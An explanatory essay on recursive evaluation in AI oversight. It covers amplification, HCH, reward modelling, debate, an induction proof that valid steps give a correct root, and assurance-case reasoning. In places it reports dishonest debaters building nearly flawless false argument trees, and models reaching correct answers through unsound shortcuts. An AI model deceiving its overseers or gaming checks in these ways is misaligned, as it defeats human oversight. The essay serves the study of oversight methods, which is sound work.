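# When locally sound decomposition steps guarantee a correct top-level answer

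## Recursive evaluation and the guarantee it needs

Recursive evaluation is a way of judging or answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, splitting those in turn, and combining the answers upward. People did this long before computers. An auditor signs off a company's accounts based on many smaller checks, and a journal editor may send the statistics in a paper to one referee and the chemistry to another. AI safety researchers have taken a particular interest in the method since about 2018. They expect AI systems to produce work that no single person can check as a whole, and they want a reason to trust the whole when people can check only the parts.

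Evaluations are usually split because they are too large to grade all at once. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch, and found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. So, with help from the papers' original authors, they broke each replication into finer and finer requirements until they estimated that an expert could grade each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers had 8,316 requirements in total, and each can be graded without grading the rest.

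For some tasks, even tens of hours would not be enough. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes work as "beyond human scale" when one person can neither do it nor take in enough of it to judge how well someone else did. Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Economic policy could be judged by economic growth several years later, but feedback that slow is nearly useless for training. Splitting a task into pieces that a person can manage is an attempt to get a judgement without that wait.

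The bet behind this is known as factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from the research organisation Ought, defines it as dividing sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. This definition leaves open how much the tasks can depend on one another.

### A small tree

Suppose Maria wants to know whether she can spend a week in Bali in March for under £2,000. This question is the root of the tree. She splits it into three subquestions: will she have a valid passport by then, can she get the week off work, and will the trip cost less than £2,000? She can answer the first by looking in a drawer and the second by asking her manager. A question that someone answers directly, without splitting it, is a leaf. She splits the cost question into flights (£900), a room (£600) and everything else (£300), which are also leaves. Every question in the tree is a node.

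A decomposition step consists of a parent question and its answer, along with the child questions and answers used to reach that answer. Maria's tree has two steps. In one, £900, £600 and £300 add up to £1,800, so the trip costs less than £2,000. In the other, she has the passport, the time and the money, so she can go.

A local check is a judgement on one step or leaf without looking at the rest of the tree. A friend who knows nothing about Maria's job can check the addition, and another can look up the fare, without either seeing the other's work. The method is attractive because a bigger question requires more checks but not harder ones.

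### Schemes that build such trees

Three of the best-known schemes for using trees like this with AI systems date from 2018. A fourth, HCH, is a slightly older thought experiment that helps explain them.

In iterated amplification, a person answers a question by first posing a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, to copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues then train the model to predict the person's final answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the person can combine its answers to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating a very large team of copies of the person. Training does not preserve the tree of subquestions, however, and the finished model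 may reach its answers in a quite different way.

The proposers acknowledged in 2018 that they had little evidence for amplification. They tested it on five toy problems, with a hand-written program splitting each problem in place of a person. One problem was to apply a permutation σ (a reshuffling of a list) many times. The program split it using the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), which means that shuffling 2k times is the same as shuffling k times and then k times again. That split is exact, which is rare outside mathematics. The experiments therefore could not show whether people can decompose messy real tasks. OpenAI's public announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being in its very early stages.

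HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised tree that Paul Christiano described in 2016. A person answers a question and can consult copies of the same arrangement, each containing a person who can do the same. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave the example of planning a holiday, where one copy of you looks up flight prices, another climates, and another travel restrictions. Nobody can build HCH, because nothing in its definition makes the copies stop asking, but it serves as a target, and amplification is a way of training a model towards it. Since every node is a person trying to give a good answer, the hope is that the person would endorse the top-level answer after far more thought than they could really give it.

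Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. A reward model is a scoring function learned from a user's feedback on an agent's behaviour. Learning from feedback fails when the user cannot tell good outcomes from bad. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose that an earlier agent, A(k−1), should help the user judge the next one, A(k). Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing how the characters develop. Together, the assistants have to cover every aspect of the novel, because the new agent might push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues hope to argue that every agent in the series is aligned with the user, and they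 compare this argument to a proof by induction on the natural numbers. But the argument is conditional on a bound on how errors accumulate from one agent to the next, which they leave as an open question.

Debate explores less of the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements to convince a judge. Asked where to go on holiday, one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single path instead of listing every consideration, and the judge treats that path as evidence about the whole tree.

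A numerical example shows how checking one path can stand in for checking a whole tree. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, a count far too long for the judge to repeat. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from some addition and subtraction, the judge has done one primality test instead of 2ⁿ. But nobody examines the branches Bob passes over, so the path is good evidence only if he would have found a flaw had there been one. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

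### Decomposition in current systems

Since then decomposition has become fairly ordinary engineering, often without a safety argument. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model split a long prompt and call itself on the pieces, which allowed it to process inputs more than ten times longer than it could otherwise take in. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) presents a checker for AI research agents that asks small questions such as "Does source X state claim Y?", because re-solving the whole task tends to reproduce the original errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) split each test item into about nine subtasks on average and gave a fifth of them to humans.

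Models now build grading trees as well. The prompts in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tell a model to start from the root "Overall response quality" and keep splitting until each node is one requirement that a judge can assess independently. Debate is still a research programme. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers recursive debates promising for widening the range of problems that people can judge correctly, but reports that existing protocols let a dishonest debater force the honest one into an unreasonably hard search for the flaw.

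### What a passed check shows

Suppose that every leaf and every step in a tree has passed its own local check. What follows about the answer at the root?

Locally sound steps do not by themselves guarantee a correct top-level answer, though some working systems are built on nearly that assumption. Starace and colleagues state that a parent node is satisfied when all its children are, so grading the leaves is enough. This must hold at every step in all 20 of their trees, and grading the leaves does not test whether it does. That depends on how carefully people wrote the trees, which took several weeks for each paper. The claim also covers only a perfect score. PaperBench gives each parent the weighted average of its children's scores, so a root score of 55% measures progress but does not certify that any particular result was replicated.

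Irving and colleagues described a related difficulty in debate. They imagined an exchange of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The judge can check each step but never understands the whole argument. In theory this need not matter, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go between masters by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. They suspected that human judges would make more mistakes under this restriction. Ought (2020) later had people evaluate arguments one step at a time and found that they could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones.

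Much of the disagreement about whether local checks are enough disappears once we distinguish plausible steps, valid steps, and correct final answers. A step is plausible if a checker accepts it or if its child answers make the parent answer likely. A step is valid if the parent answer must be correct whenever all its child answers are correct. Whether the final answer is correct depends only on the answer at the root, regardless of how it was reached.

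In Maria's tree, the step that treats a passport, time off and money as enough for a holiday is plausible but not valid. Most of her friends would accept it, but she may need a visa, so all three child answers can be correct while the airline refuses to let her board. If she can buy a visa on arrival, then "yes" was the correct answer, although her reasoning had not established it. Her cost step is valid because the "everything else" question covers whatever the flights and the room leave out, so three correct figures that add up to £1,800 establish the total cost. The conclusion may still be wrong if the £900 fare is last year's.

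The annotation guide for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematics step by step, uses different distinctions. In one example, a solution adds 5 to an incorrect earlier result and gets 8. Annotators must mark the new step incorrect, even though the addition is right. That is sensible for deciding which lines of a solution to believe, but it is not a local check, because the annotator has to know whether the earlier line was right. In the vocabulary used here, the addition is a valid step with an incorrect child, and the check on the child should catch the error. Annotators must also verify steps that merely sound plausible. When a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they must confirm that the argument carries over.

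A correct final answer is also weak evidence about the steps that led to it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited correct answers from leading AI models on hard science and mathematics problems. They judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of those answers, depending on the model, came from shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. The audit checked whether a solution used the skill that the problem was meant to test, so a flagged solution can still be valid. In one flagged case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested the nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This was not the intended method, but it does prove the answer, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Other shortcuts on their list are invalid, such as inferring a general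 rule from a handful of cases. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that scoring by final answer does not apply to theorem proving, where the goal is the derivation itself.

Not all of the 2018 proposals require valid steps. Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers help "at all" with the parent question, since the model can learn from even a slightly better answer. That may be a good standard for training, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, because the parent answer can be wrong even when the subanswers help.

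Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a case in which an AI system writes ten research papers, each offering evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with any of them. But if all ten rely on the same unproven assumption, someone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident that the successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues say it is unclear whether recursive reward modelling, debate or iterated amplification works for research tasks of this kind. One reason is that some subtasks will still call for judgements on which experts disagree. The other is that existing protocols cannot properly combine uncertain, correlated answers.

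In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano count an argument tree as flawed if some node does not follow from its children, or if some answer in it is clearly worse than the honest alternative. They also found that people defending a false answer could often build a tree with very few such flaws, which neither side could locate. Almost every step in such a tree is correct, so a judge who checks only a few will usually be unable to distinguish it from an honest tree, in which every step is correct.

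## The induction from correct leaves to a correct root

A tree with no flaws at all does guarantee its top-level answer. The proof takes five lines, and each line takes something for granted.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a finite tree of questions, each with a proposed answer. If every leaf answer is correct and every decomposition step is valid, then the root answer is correct.

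The proof uses each node's height, which measures how far up the tree the node is. A leaf has height 0, and any other node's height is one more than that of its highest child.

1. The tree is finite, so every node has a height.
2. A node of height 0 is a leaf, so its answer is correct. (This is the base case.)
3. Suppose every node of height h or less has a correct answer, and take any node of height h + 1. Its children all have height h or less, so their answers are correct.
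4. The step from those children to their parent is valid, so the parent's answer is correct too. (Lines 3 and 4 together are the inductive step.)
5. Correctness therefore passes from height 0 to height 1, from height 1 to height 2, and so on up to the root.

For example, the question of how many primes are at most 20 can be split into two leaves, one for the numbers from 1 to 10 and one for those from 11 to 20. The first leaf's answer is 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7) and the second's is also 4 (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the root's answer is 4 + 4 = 8. The step is valid because every whole number from 1 to 20 is in exactly one of the two ranges, so adding the counts includes each prime exactly once. Anyone can check each leaf by testing ten numbers.

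The inductive step applies only once in this tree. It applies twice if we split the range from 11 to 20 again, into 11 to 15 (two primes) and 16 to 20 (two more). The count for 11 to 20 is now the answer at a node of height 1, and the root has height 2. The inductive step first gives 2 + 2 = 4 and then 4 + 4 = 8. The second addition doesn't depend on how the count for 11 to 20 was reached, because the inductive step uses only the children's answers. This is why local checks can together give a guarantee about the whole tree, however tall it is.

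### The same induction in logic

Logicians use the same argument to show that formal proofs can be trusted. A formal proof, or derivation, is a tree in which the leaves are premises, each step applies one of a fixed list of inference rules, and the root is the conclusion. A system of rules is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. *Metatheory*, a set of course notes from Harvey Mudd College, outlines the proof of soundness. Every rule preserves truth and every derivation has finitely many lines, so induction on the number of lines shows that every derivation preserves truth.

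The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* carries out this induction one rule at a time. One rule lets us infer the single statement "φ and ψ" from the two statements φ and ψ. Suppose we have derived φ from premises Γ₁ and ψ from premises Γ₂. By the induction hypothesis, φ is true under every interpretation (every way of giving the symbols a meaning) that makes all of Γ₁ true, and the same holds for ψ and Γ₂. Any interpretation that makes all the premises in both sets true therefore makes both φ and ψ true, so it makes "φ and ψ" true by the meaning of "and". The other rules need similar arguments.

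Local soundness is much easier to establish in logic. The Harvey Mudd system has about a dozen rules, and proving that each one preserves truth covers every derivation built from them. A tree of ordinary questions has no such list of rules, so someone has to judge each step separately.

A valid derivation can contain false lines. To prove that √2 is irrational, we suppose that it equals a fraction a/b and derive a contradiction, so several lines of the proof are false. The induction therefore has to establish that each line is true whenever the assumptions it depends on are true. The same applies to recursive evaluation. If a subquestion begins with "suppose that", its answer has to include that supposition. Otherwise, a local checker may reject a correct answer or, worse, someone at a higher level may rely on it unconditionally.

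Another rule shows that a step's validity can depend on what else is in a derivation. If we know that someone stole a bicycle, we may call the thief t and see what follows, but only if t is a fresh name. If t already stands for the neighbour, we could "prove" that the neighbour did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's soundness proof relies on this restriction. A checker can enforce it without reading the whole derivation only because each line lists the premises it rests on.

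### Correct answers from flawed trees

The theorem gives conditions that are enough for a correct root. It does not say that the root is wrong when those conditions fail.

Suppose one person mistakes 9 for a prime and reports five primes up to 10, while another overlooks 19 and reports three from 11 to 20. The root, 5 + 3 = 8, is correct although both leaves are wrong. An invalid step can also lead to a correct root. Someone might correctly count four primes up to 10 and conclude that there must be eight up to 20 because 20 is twice 10. The same reasoning would give 16 primes up to 40, but there are only 12.

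This is common in the work of AI models. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) split 1,000 solutions from a small model into steps and had each step judged separately. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% were correct.

A correct root does not show that the steps below it are sound, and a model may have no sounder steps to offer. Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Their strongest instruction reduced the share of correct final answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined 27.3% of the problems, up from none. This suggests that the models had reached some of their earlier correct answers through shortcuts that they could not replace with sound steps.

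In some trees, a single false leaf does make the root false. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely it is that an AI agent has completed its task. They start from the claim that the task is complete and have a model split that claim into smaller ones. For a bug fix, the first split might be "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The children should be sufficient, meaning that together they imply the parent, and each should be necessary, meaning that the parent cannot be true without it. King and colleagues prove by the same induction that if every split meets both conditions, the root is true exactly when all the leaves are true.

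A step is valid if its subclaims are sufficient for the claim above them. They don't also have to be necessary, and in many good trees they aren't. If Maria's room in Bali costs £700 instead of £600, that leaf is wrong, but her trip still costs less than £2,000. A checker who finds the mistake has shown that her argument doesn't work as written, but not that she can't afford to go.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

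The contrapositive of the theorem is that if the root is wrong, at least one leaf is wrong or at least one step is invalid. This suggests a way to find a fault. The search starts at the wrong root and checks its children. If they are all correct, the root's own step is invalid. If one is wrong, the search moves to that child and repeats the check. In a finite tree, the search must end at an invalid step or a wrong leaf.

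Programmers have used this search for decades under the name of algorithmic debugging. Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, give the example of a faulty program for sorting lists. Given the list [1, 3], it returns [3, 1]. The debugger builds a tree of all the smaller computations that led to this result, and asks the programmer whether each result is right:

- Sorting [1, 3] gives [3, 1]. Wrong.
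- Sorting [3] gives [3]. Right.
- Inserting 1 into [3] gives [3, 1]. Wrong.
- Inserting 1 into an empty list gives [1]. Right.

The third computation is wrong, although the only computation it depends on, the fourth, is right. The bug must therefore be in the rule that connects them, and the programmer finds it without reading any code. The program indeed has "greater than or equal to" where it should have "less than or equal to".

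Instead of going down one level at a time, the debugger can ask about nodes that cut the remaining tree roughly in half. If the answer is "wrong", it keeps only that node and its descendants. If the answer is "right", it discards them. A discarded subtree may still contain mistakes that cancel out, like the miscounted primes, but if we treat the correct node as a correct leaf, the theorem still applies to the rest of the tree, so there must be a fault there too. Insa and Silva simulated a bug at every possible place in 28 programs. Their best strategy asked about 13% of the nodes on average, whereas stepping through the tree asked about 51%. In the largest tree, with 4,619 nodes, about 12 questions were enough.

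Debate relies on a similar search for a flaw, but algorithmic debugging depends on a programmer who can tell at every node whether the result is right. Anyone can see that [3, 1] is out of order, but in a debate about a hard question, there may be nobody who can tell which of ten subclaims is wrong.

By the contrapositive, if the root is wrong, then some leaf or step has a flaw, but there is no guarantee that anyone can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore proposes a form of debate in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of pointing to the flaw.

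### Listing the implication as a child

A wrong root can come from a wrong leaf or from an invalid step, and people are more likely to overlook an invalid step because nobody has written it down as a claim. Rafael Harth, who has tried to formalize factored cognition, addresses this by adding to every step one more child, the implication statement, which claims that the other children together imply the parent. In the primes tree, this statement would be "If there are 4 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20, there are 8 up to 20." Anyone who rejects the answer 8 must then reject at least one of the three children.

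An implication statement can have children. Its children here are the claims that every whole number from 1 to 20 lies in one of the two ranges and that none lies in both. Harth sees no sharp line between implications and other statements. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" is technically a claim about what follows from the axioms of set theory, even though it feels like a plain fact.

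Writing the implication down also makes it easier to challenge. Maria's friends accepted her reasoning about the holiday without much thought. If her tree had contained the sentence "a passport, a week off and enough money are all I need to go", one of them might have asked about a visa.

When "A and B together imply C" is listed as a child alongside "A" and "B", somebody still has to infer "C" from the three children. Listing that inference as another child would only create another inference of the same kind. But this last inference has the same form in every step, so we only have to trust it once, and everything specific to the question is in a child that someone can dispute.

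Harth also defines a cognition space to describe which trees a given person can check. It is a pair (S, d), where S is the set of statements the person could consider and d assigns each statement a positive number for how difficult it is to verify. Verifying a statement can be much harder than understanding it. For example, "given any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside it" is easy enough to understand, but most people would struggle to verify it without help.

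We can choose the scale so that the hardest statement the person can verify directly has difficulty 1. Let D₀ be the set of statements with difficulty 1 or less. Let D₁ contain everything in D₀, plus every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements in D₀, including the implication statement. D₂ adds every statement that has such an explanation in D₁, and so on.

Harth then considers an idealised debate in which both debaters are as capable as possible and the first is honest. The honest debater gives an answer and an explanation, and her opponent points to one of the statements in it, which may be the implication. She either explains that statement in turn or ends the debate there, in which case she wins only if the judge can verify it. Her opponent will steer towards the hardest final statement he can reach, so she should choose the tree whose hardest final statement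 is least difficult. She can win if that statement's difficulty is 1 or less.

Harth proves that this happens exactly when her answer belongs to one of the sets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. The proof is again an induction on the height of the tree, with "the judge can come to verify it" in place of "correct". It shows that an honest debater can win with such an answer, but it does not rule out a dishonest debater also winning by ending on a false statement that looks easy to verify.

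### Who has to find the tree

The theorem applies to a tree that already exists. It does not guarantee that a good tree exists for a given question, or that anyone could find it. In a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah separated these two issues by distinguishing two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis.

In the strong version, a human can take any question and either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has some tree that supports this answer and that a human can verify, checking each leaf directly and each parent answer assuming its child answers are correct. Shah adds that the human must never accept a wrong parent answer when the child answers are correct. Any step that passes the check is then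 valid, so the theorem applies.

HCH needs the strong version, and so does iterated amplification if its answers are to be guaranteed correct, because in both the human has to come up with the subquestions. Debate needs only the weak version, plus debaters capable enough to find the tree. An honest debater with such a tree states the subanswers and claims that the answer follows from them. Each time the opponent disputes a subanswer, the debate moves one level closer to a leaf, where the judge can see that the honest debater is right.

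Harth illustrates the gap between the two versions with a toy example in which a question has many possible explanations but only one that is easy to verify. A person in HCH has time to try a hundred of them at random. If there are 10,000, she has a 1% chance of finding the easy one, whereas an ideal debater would present it. Real mathematics can be like this. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is unlikely to begin by asking how to build a new prime from a finite set of primes, though they could follow the argument once they saw it.

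Harth concludes that HCH would probably not be superintelligent. Shah is less pessimistic because amplification aims to approximate an enormous tree, perhaps one with 2¹⁰⁰ people in it, and a tree that large may make it feasible to try nearly every split. They disagree largely about whether such a brute-force search should count. If it does, HCH can eventually find any verifiable tree that exists, given a large enough budget.

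Even the weak version can't be true of every fact. Demski asks us to suppose that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates. "Fish" would then be the true answer to a question about that lunch, but no tree, however large, could establish it from what we know today. Shah replied that by "correct" he meant the answer we would want an AI system to give if we knew everything it knew. Here, that answer would be that nobody can tell. With this definition, the hypothesis can still hold, but a correct root may not give the true answer.

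Classical logic is complete as well as sound, so every valid argument has a derivation, though it may not be a short one. For a formula that is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables, the construction in the Harvey Mudd College notes treats each assignment as a separate case. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion cases. No comparable completeness theorem covers questions about economic policy or the safety of an AI system.

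Decomposition trees produced by a model or by heuristics are often flawed. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), which studies symbolic differentiation, reports that 21.6% of heuristic splits fail formal verification. Its own method requires each subproblem to be strictly easier than its parent, to help solve the parent, and to follow from a formal rule. Differentiation suits this method because its rules determine how to split almost any problem, but few other subjects have such rules.

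King and colleagues checked 300 trees from two models on a wider range of tasks, using three models as judges. On software-engineering tasks, the children implied their parent in an average of 92% to 99% of GPT-5.6 Sol's splits, depending on the judge. For the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B, the range was 67% to 82%. Both models did worse at restating a general claim in terms of the specific task without changing its meaning, which GPT-5.6 Sol managed 41% to 75% of the time. The judges looked at the same trees, so the width of that last range reflects their disagreement, and their verdicts are better evidence that a step is plausible than that it is valid. Although the theorem does not apply to the flawed trees, they still gave better-calibrated estimates of success than asking a model for one overall judgement.

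### Where each assumption enters the proof

Line 1 gives every node a height, which assumes that every branch of the tree ends. If a question depends on a subquestion that depends on the original question, neither has a height and the proof cannot start.

Line 2 is the claim that the leaf answers are correct. This requires each leaf question to have a correct answer, and the later lines require the same of every question above the leaves. In practice, a checker may also accept a wrong answer, so a passed check does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

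The assumption that is easiest to miss is in line 3, which passes the answer established by a child's subtree to the parent's step as though the two were the same claim. They are the same only if the words mean the same thing in both places. Suppose the friend who looks up Maria's flights gives "£900" as the one-way fare, but Maria adds it as the round-trip fare. The total is then wrong, even though the fare and the addition are both correct.

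Line 4 requires the step to be valid. If the child answers only make the parent answer likely, line 4 does not follow, and neither the parent answer nor any answer above it is guaranteed to be correct.

Line 5 extends correctness from the leaves to the root, so the earlier lines must hold at every leaf and every step. If only 99 of a tree's 100 steps are valid, the theorem does not establish whether its root is correct.

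## Steps that imply the parent answer and steps that only support it

Suppose someone wants to know how many primes there are up to 20, and the only subquestion they ask is how many of them are odd. The answer is 7 (3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). Since nearly all primes are odd, they give 7 as the answer to the parent question too. The child answer is correct, but the parent answer is wrong because 2 is also prime.

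Here the child answer supports the parent answer without implying it. The step looks even better over a larger range, since all but one of the 78,498 primes up to a million are odd, but counting only the odd ones still gives the wrong total.

The induction cannot use a step like this, because it has established only that the children are correct. The next step up may then start from a wrong answer. For example, if the next question is whether the number of primes up to 20 is even, someone who relies on the 7 will answer no. That step is valid, but the right answer is yes.

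Evidence can also fail to support a conclusion even when each step in between supports the next. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a card drawn from a deck. Learning that the card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, and if it is the ace of hearts, it must be red. But learning that the card is an ace doesn't change the chance that it is red, which stays at 1 in 2. Someone who checked only whether each claim supports the next would accept both steps, and so accept a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

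Implication, unlike mere support, carries through a chain of any length. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Steps that make their parents very likely fall between the two. A short chain of them may still lead to a likely conclusion, but the doubt accumulates with each step.

### The argument from safety engineering

Safety engineers disagree about whether the steps in their arguments need to be valid. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, they write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, secure or correct. An assurance case is usually a tree whose root is the main claim, such as that the system is safe. Engineers split this claim into subclaims until they can support each one with evidence such as test results.

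John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that the subclaims in every step must imply the claim above them. In a simplified example from *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020), the top-level claim is that a piece of aircraft software is correct. The subclaims are that engineers have tested the software adequately and that the software they tested is the software they are installing. Without the second subclaim, the testing could be flawless and the aircraft could still be running a different version.

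Rushby's main argument uses the idea of a defeater, a claim that would leave our belief unjustified if we came to accept it. In an example he borrows from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for her reasoning. Rushby wants safety arguments to be so thorough that nobody can think of a defeater that hasn't already been answered. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, some further fact could be compatible with all of them and still make the claim false. In the odd-primes tree, 2 being prime is such a fact.

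An earlier paper, *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015), argues that people have to check a large assurance case in pieces, and that they can do so if its steps are valid. The checker asks whether each step's subclaims imply its claim, and whether each claim means the same thing where it is established as where it is used. Someone who accepts a step that only supports its claim admits that there is a gap. If they think the gap is insignificant, they could have called the step valid, and if they think another part of the argument covers it, the check is no longer local.

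Rushby also argues that we can't estimate how much doubt the gap in a supportive step leaves. Adding whatever is missing would make the step valid, and if we knew anything about what was missing, it would be irresponsible not to add it. So, he reasons, we must be ignorant of what is missing and can't judge how much it matters.

This last argument goes too far. Insurers use past accident rates to price accidents whose causes they can't foresee. Similarly, if an auditor found gaps in 30 of 1,000 comparable steps, we could estimate the chance of a gap in the next one at roughly 3%. Rushby himself suggests using experience with similar systems to justify confidence in a whole assurance case. Still, a checker can't tell from that rate whether the particular step they are checking has a gap.

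### Weighing evidence at the leaves

In Rushby's account, engineers weigh the evidence for each leaf claim and accept the claim once the evidence is strong enough. Strong evidence is much more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Rushby does not require the evidence to imply the claim, because tests cover only some of the situations software will meet, so no amount of testing can prove it correct.

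A set of subclaims either implies the claim above it or doesn't, but evidence can support a claim more or less strongly. Rushby illustrates this with invented numbers. Correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time, partly because the method for judging test results is unreliable. If engineers begin testing only when they are confident that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes 13% of the time, so passing is stronger evidence that the software is correct.

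A leaf can also contain an unstated inference. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method separates what evidence measures from what people want to conclude from it. They illustrate why with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine. This difference didn't justify armouring the fuselage, because the figures covered only planes that had returned, and most planes with heavy engine damage had not. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

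Anyone who checked the bullet-hole counts on the surviving planes would have found them correct. The mistake was in the unstated inference from where those planes had been hit to where armour would help planes survive. In Assurance 2.0, engineers must write these as two separate claims and justify inferring the second from the first.

### Whether real-world steps can be valid

Many people who study arguments reject Rushby's standard. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" for treating everyday arguments as attempts at deductive proof. She meant it as a criticism, because most informal arguments don't work that way. Most other accounts of assurance cases require only that subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them, and some researchers hold that real systems are too complex and uncertain for anything stronger.

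The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar difficulty about science. According to the law of thermal expansion, a metal bar's change in length is proportional to its change in temperature. But this fails if the bar is partly encased in something rigid, or if someone is hammering one end flat. We can add these exceptions to the law, but there will always be others. If even a law of physics needs an open-ended list of exceptions before it implies anything about a particular bar, a claim that an aircraft is safe will surely need one too.

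Rushby replies that the purpose of an assurance case is to manage complexity and uncertainty. He would have engineers list the exceptions that matter for their system, claim explicitly that the list is sufficient, and give evidence for that claim. The engineers may be wrong, but reviewers will know exactly what to challenge. He prefers this to what he calls "the limp veracity of inductive arguments", which are true only because they leave room for unnamed exceptions. In his 2015 paper, he concedes that strictly valid steps may be very hard to construct, and that the conclusion remains uncertain because the evidence at the leaves is uncertain.

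Both sides agree that nobody can prove an aircraft safe, but they disagree about where in the tree to put the doubt. Rushby's answer is better if different people will check different parts. A team can assign someone to check a doubtful leaf, but everyone can easily ignore a vague doubt about whether a set of subclaims is sufficient. His critics are right, however, that moving a doubt to a leaf doesn't reduce it.

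### Adding the missing premise

The usual way to repair a supportive step is to add the premise that would make it valid. In the odd-primes tree, this premise is "every prime up to 20 is odd". If there are 7 odd primes and no others, there are 7 primes, so the step is valid. But the new premise is false, and anyone who checks the numbers in order will soon reach 2, which is an even prime. The repair has moved the mistake from the step to a leaf, where it is much easier to find. A correct tree would instead add "2 is the only even prime up to 20" and give the answer 8.

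Bloomfield and Rushby call the added premise a side-claim. They point out that "if the side-claim is true, the subclaims imply the parent" is logically equivalent to "the side-claim and the subclaims together imply the parent". A side-claim is therefore another child and needs support like any other. It is usually more informative than Harth's implication statement because it gives the fact that makes the implication hold, for example that the list of cases is complete.

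Adding a premise can make any step valid, because we can always add "if the children are correct, then so is the parent". This repair is useful only if the new premise is easier to check than the parent was.

Sometimes the steps imply the parent answer. If none of a program's components can cause a certain kind of error, the program may be free of it too, provided that the list of components is complete and that combining them can't cause the error. Engineers can check both conditions against the design. Similarly, a system that has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and whose three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, will meet the limit if the connections between the parts add no more than 1 millisecond, which engineers can measure.

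A complete list of parts isn't always enough. Rushby notes that we can't show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Parts that are safe on their own may be dangerous in combination, so the side-claim would have to cover how they interact, which could be nearly as hard to check as the safety of the whole plane.

Hazards are harder still, because nobody has a definitive list of everything that could go wrong. Engineers often argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard, and this step is valid only if they have found all the hazards. Rushby would make that an explicit side-claim, backed by evidence including the method they used to look for hazards, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past. He insists that this is "not a trick", and it does make engineers produce evidence that a merely supportive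 step would not have required. But a diligent search using a good method still only supports the claim that the list is complete.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when this kind of claim gets too little attention. Two of these aircraft crashed after a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. According to Rushby, the software met its requirements as far as anyone knows, but the requirements themselves were flawed. The false claim, and the one that needed better evidence, was that software meeting these requirements would be safe.

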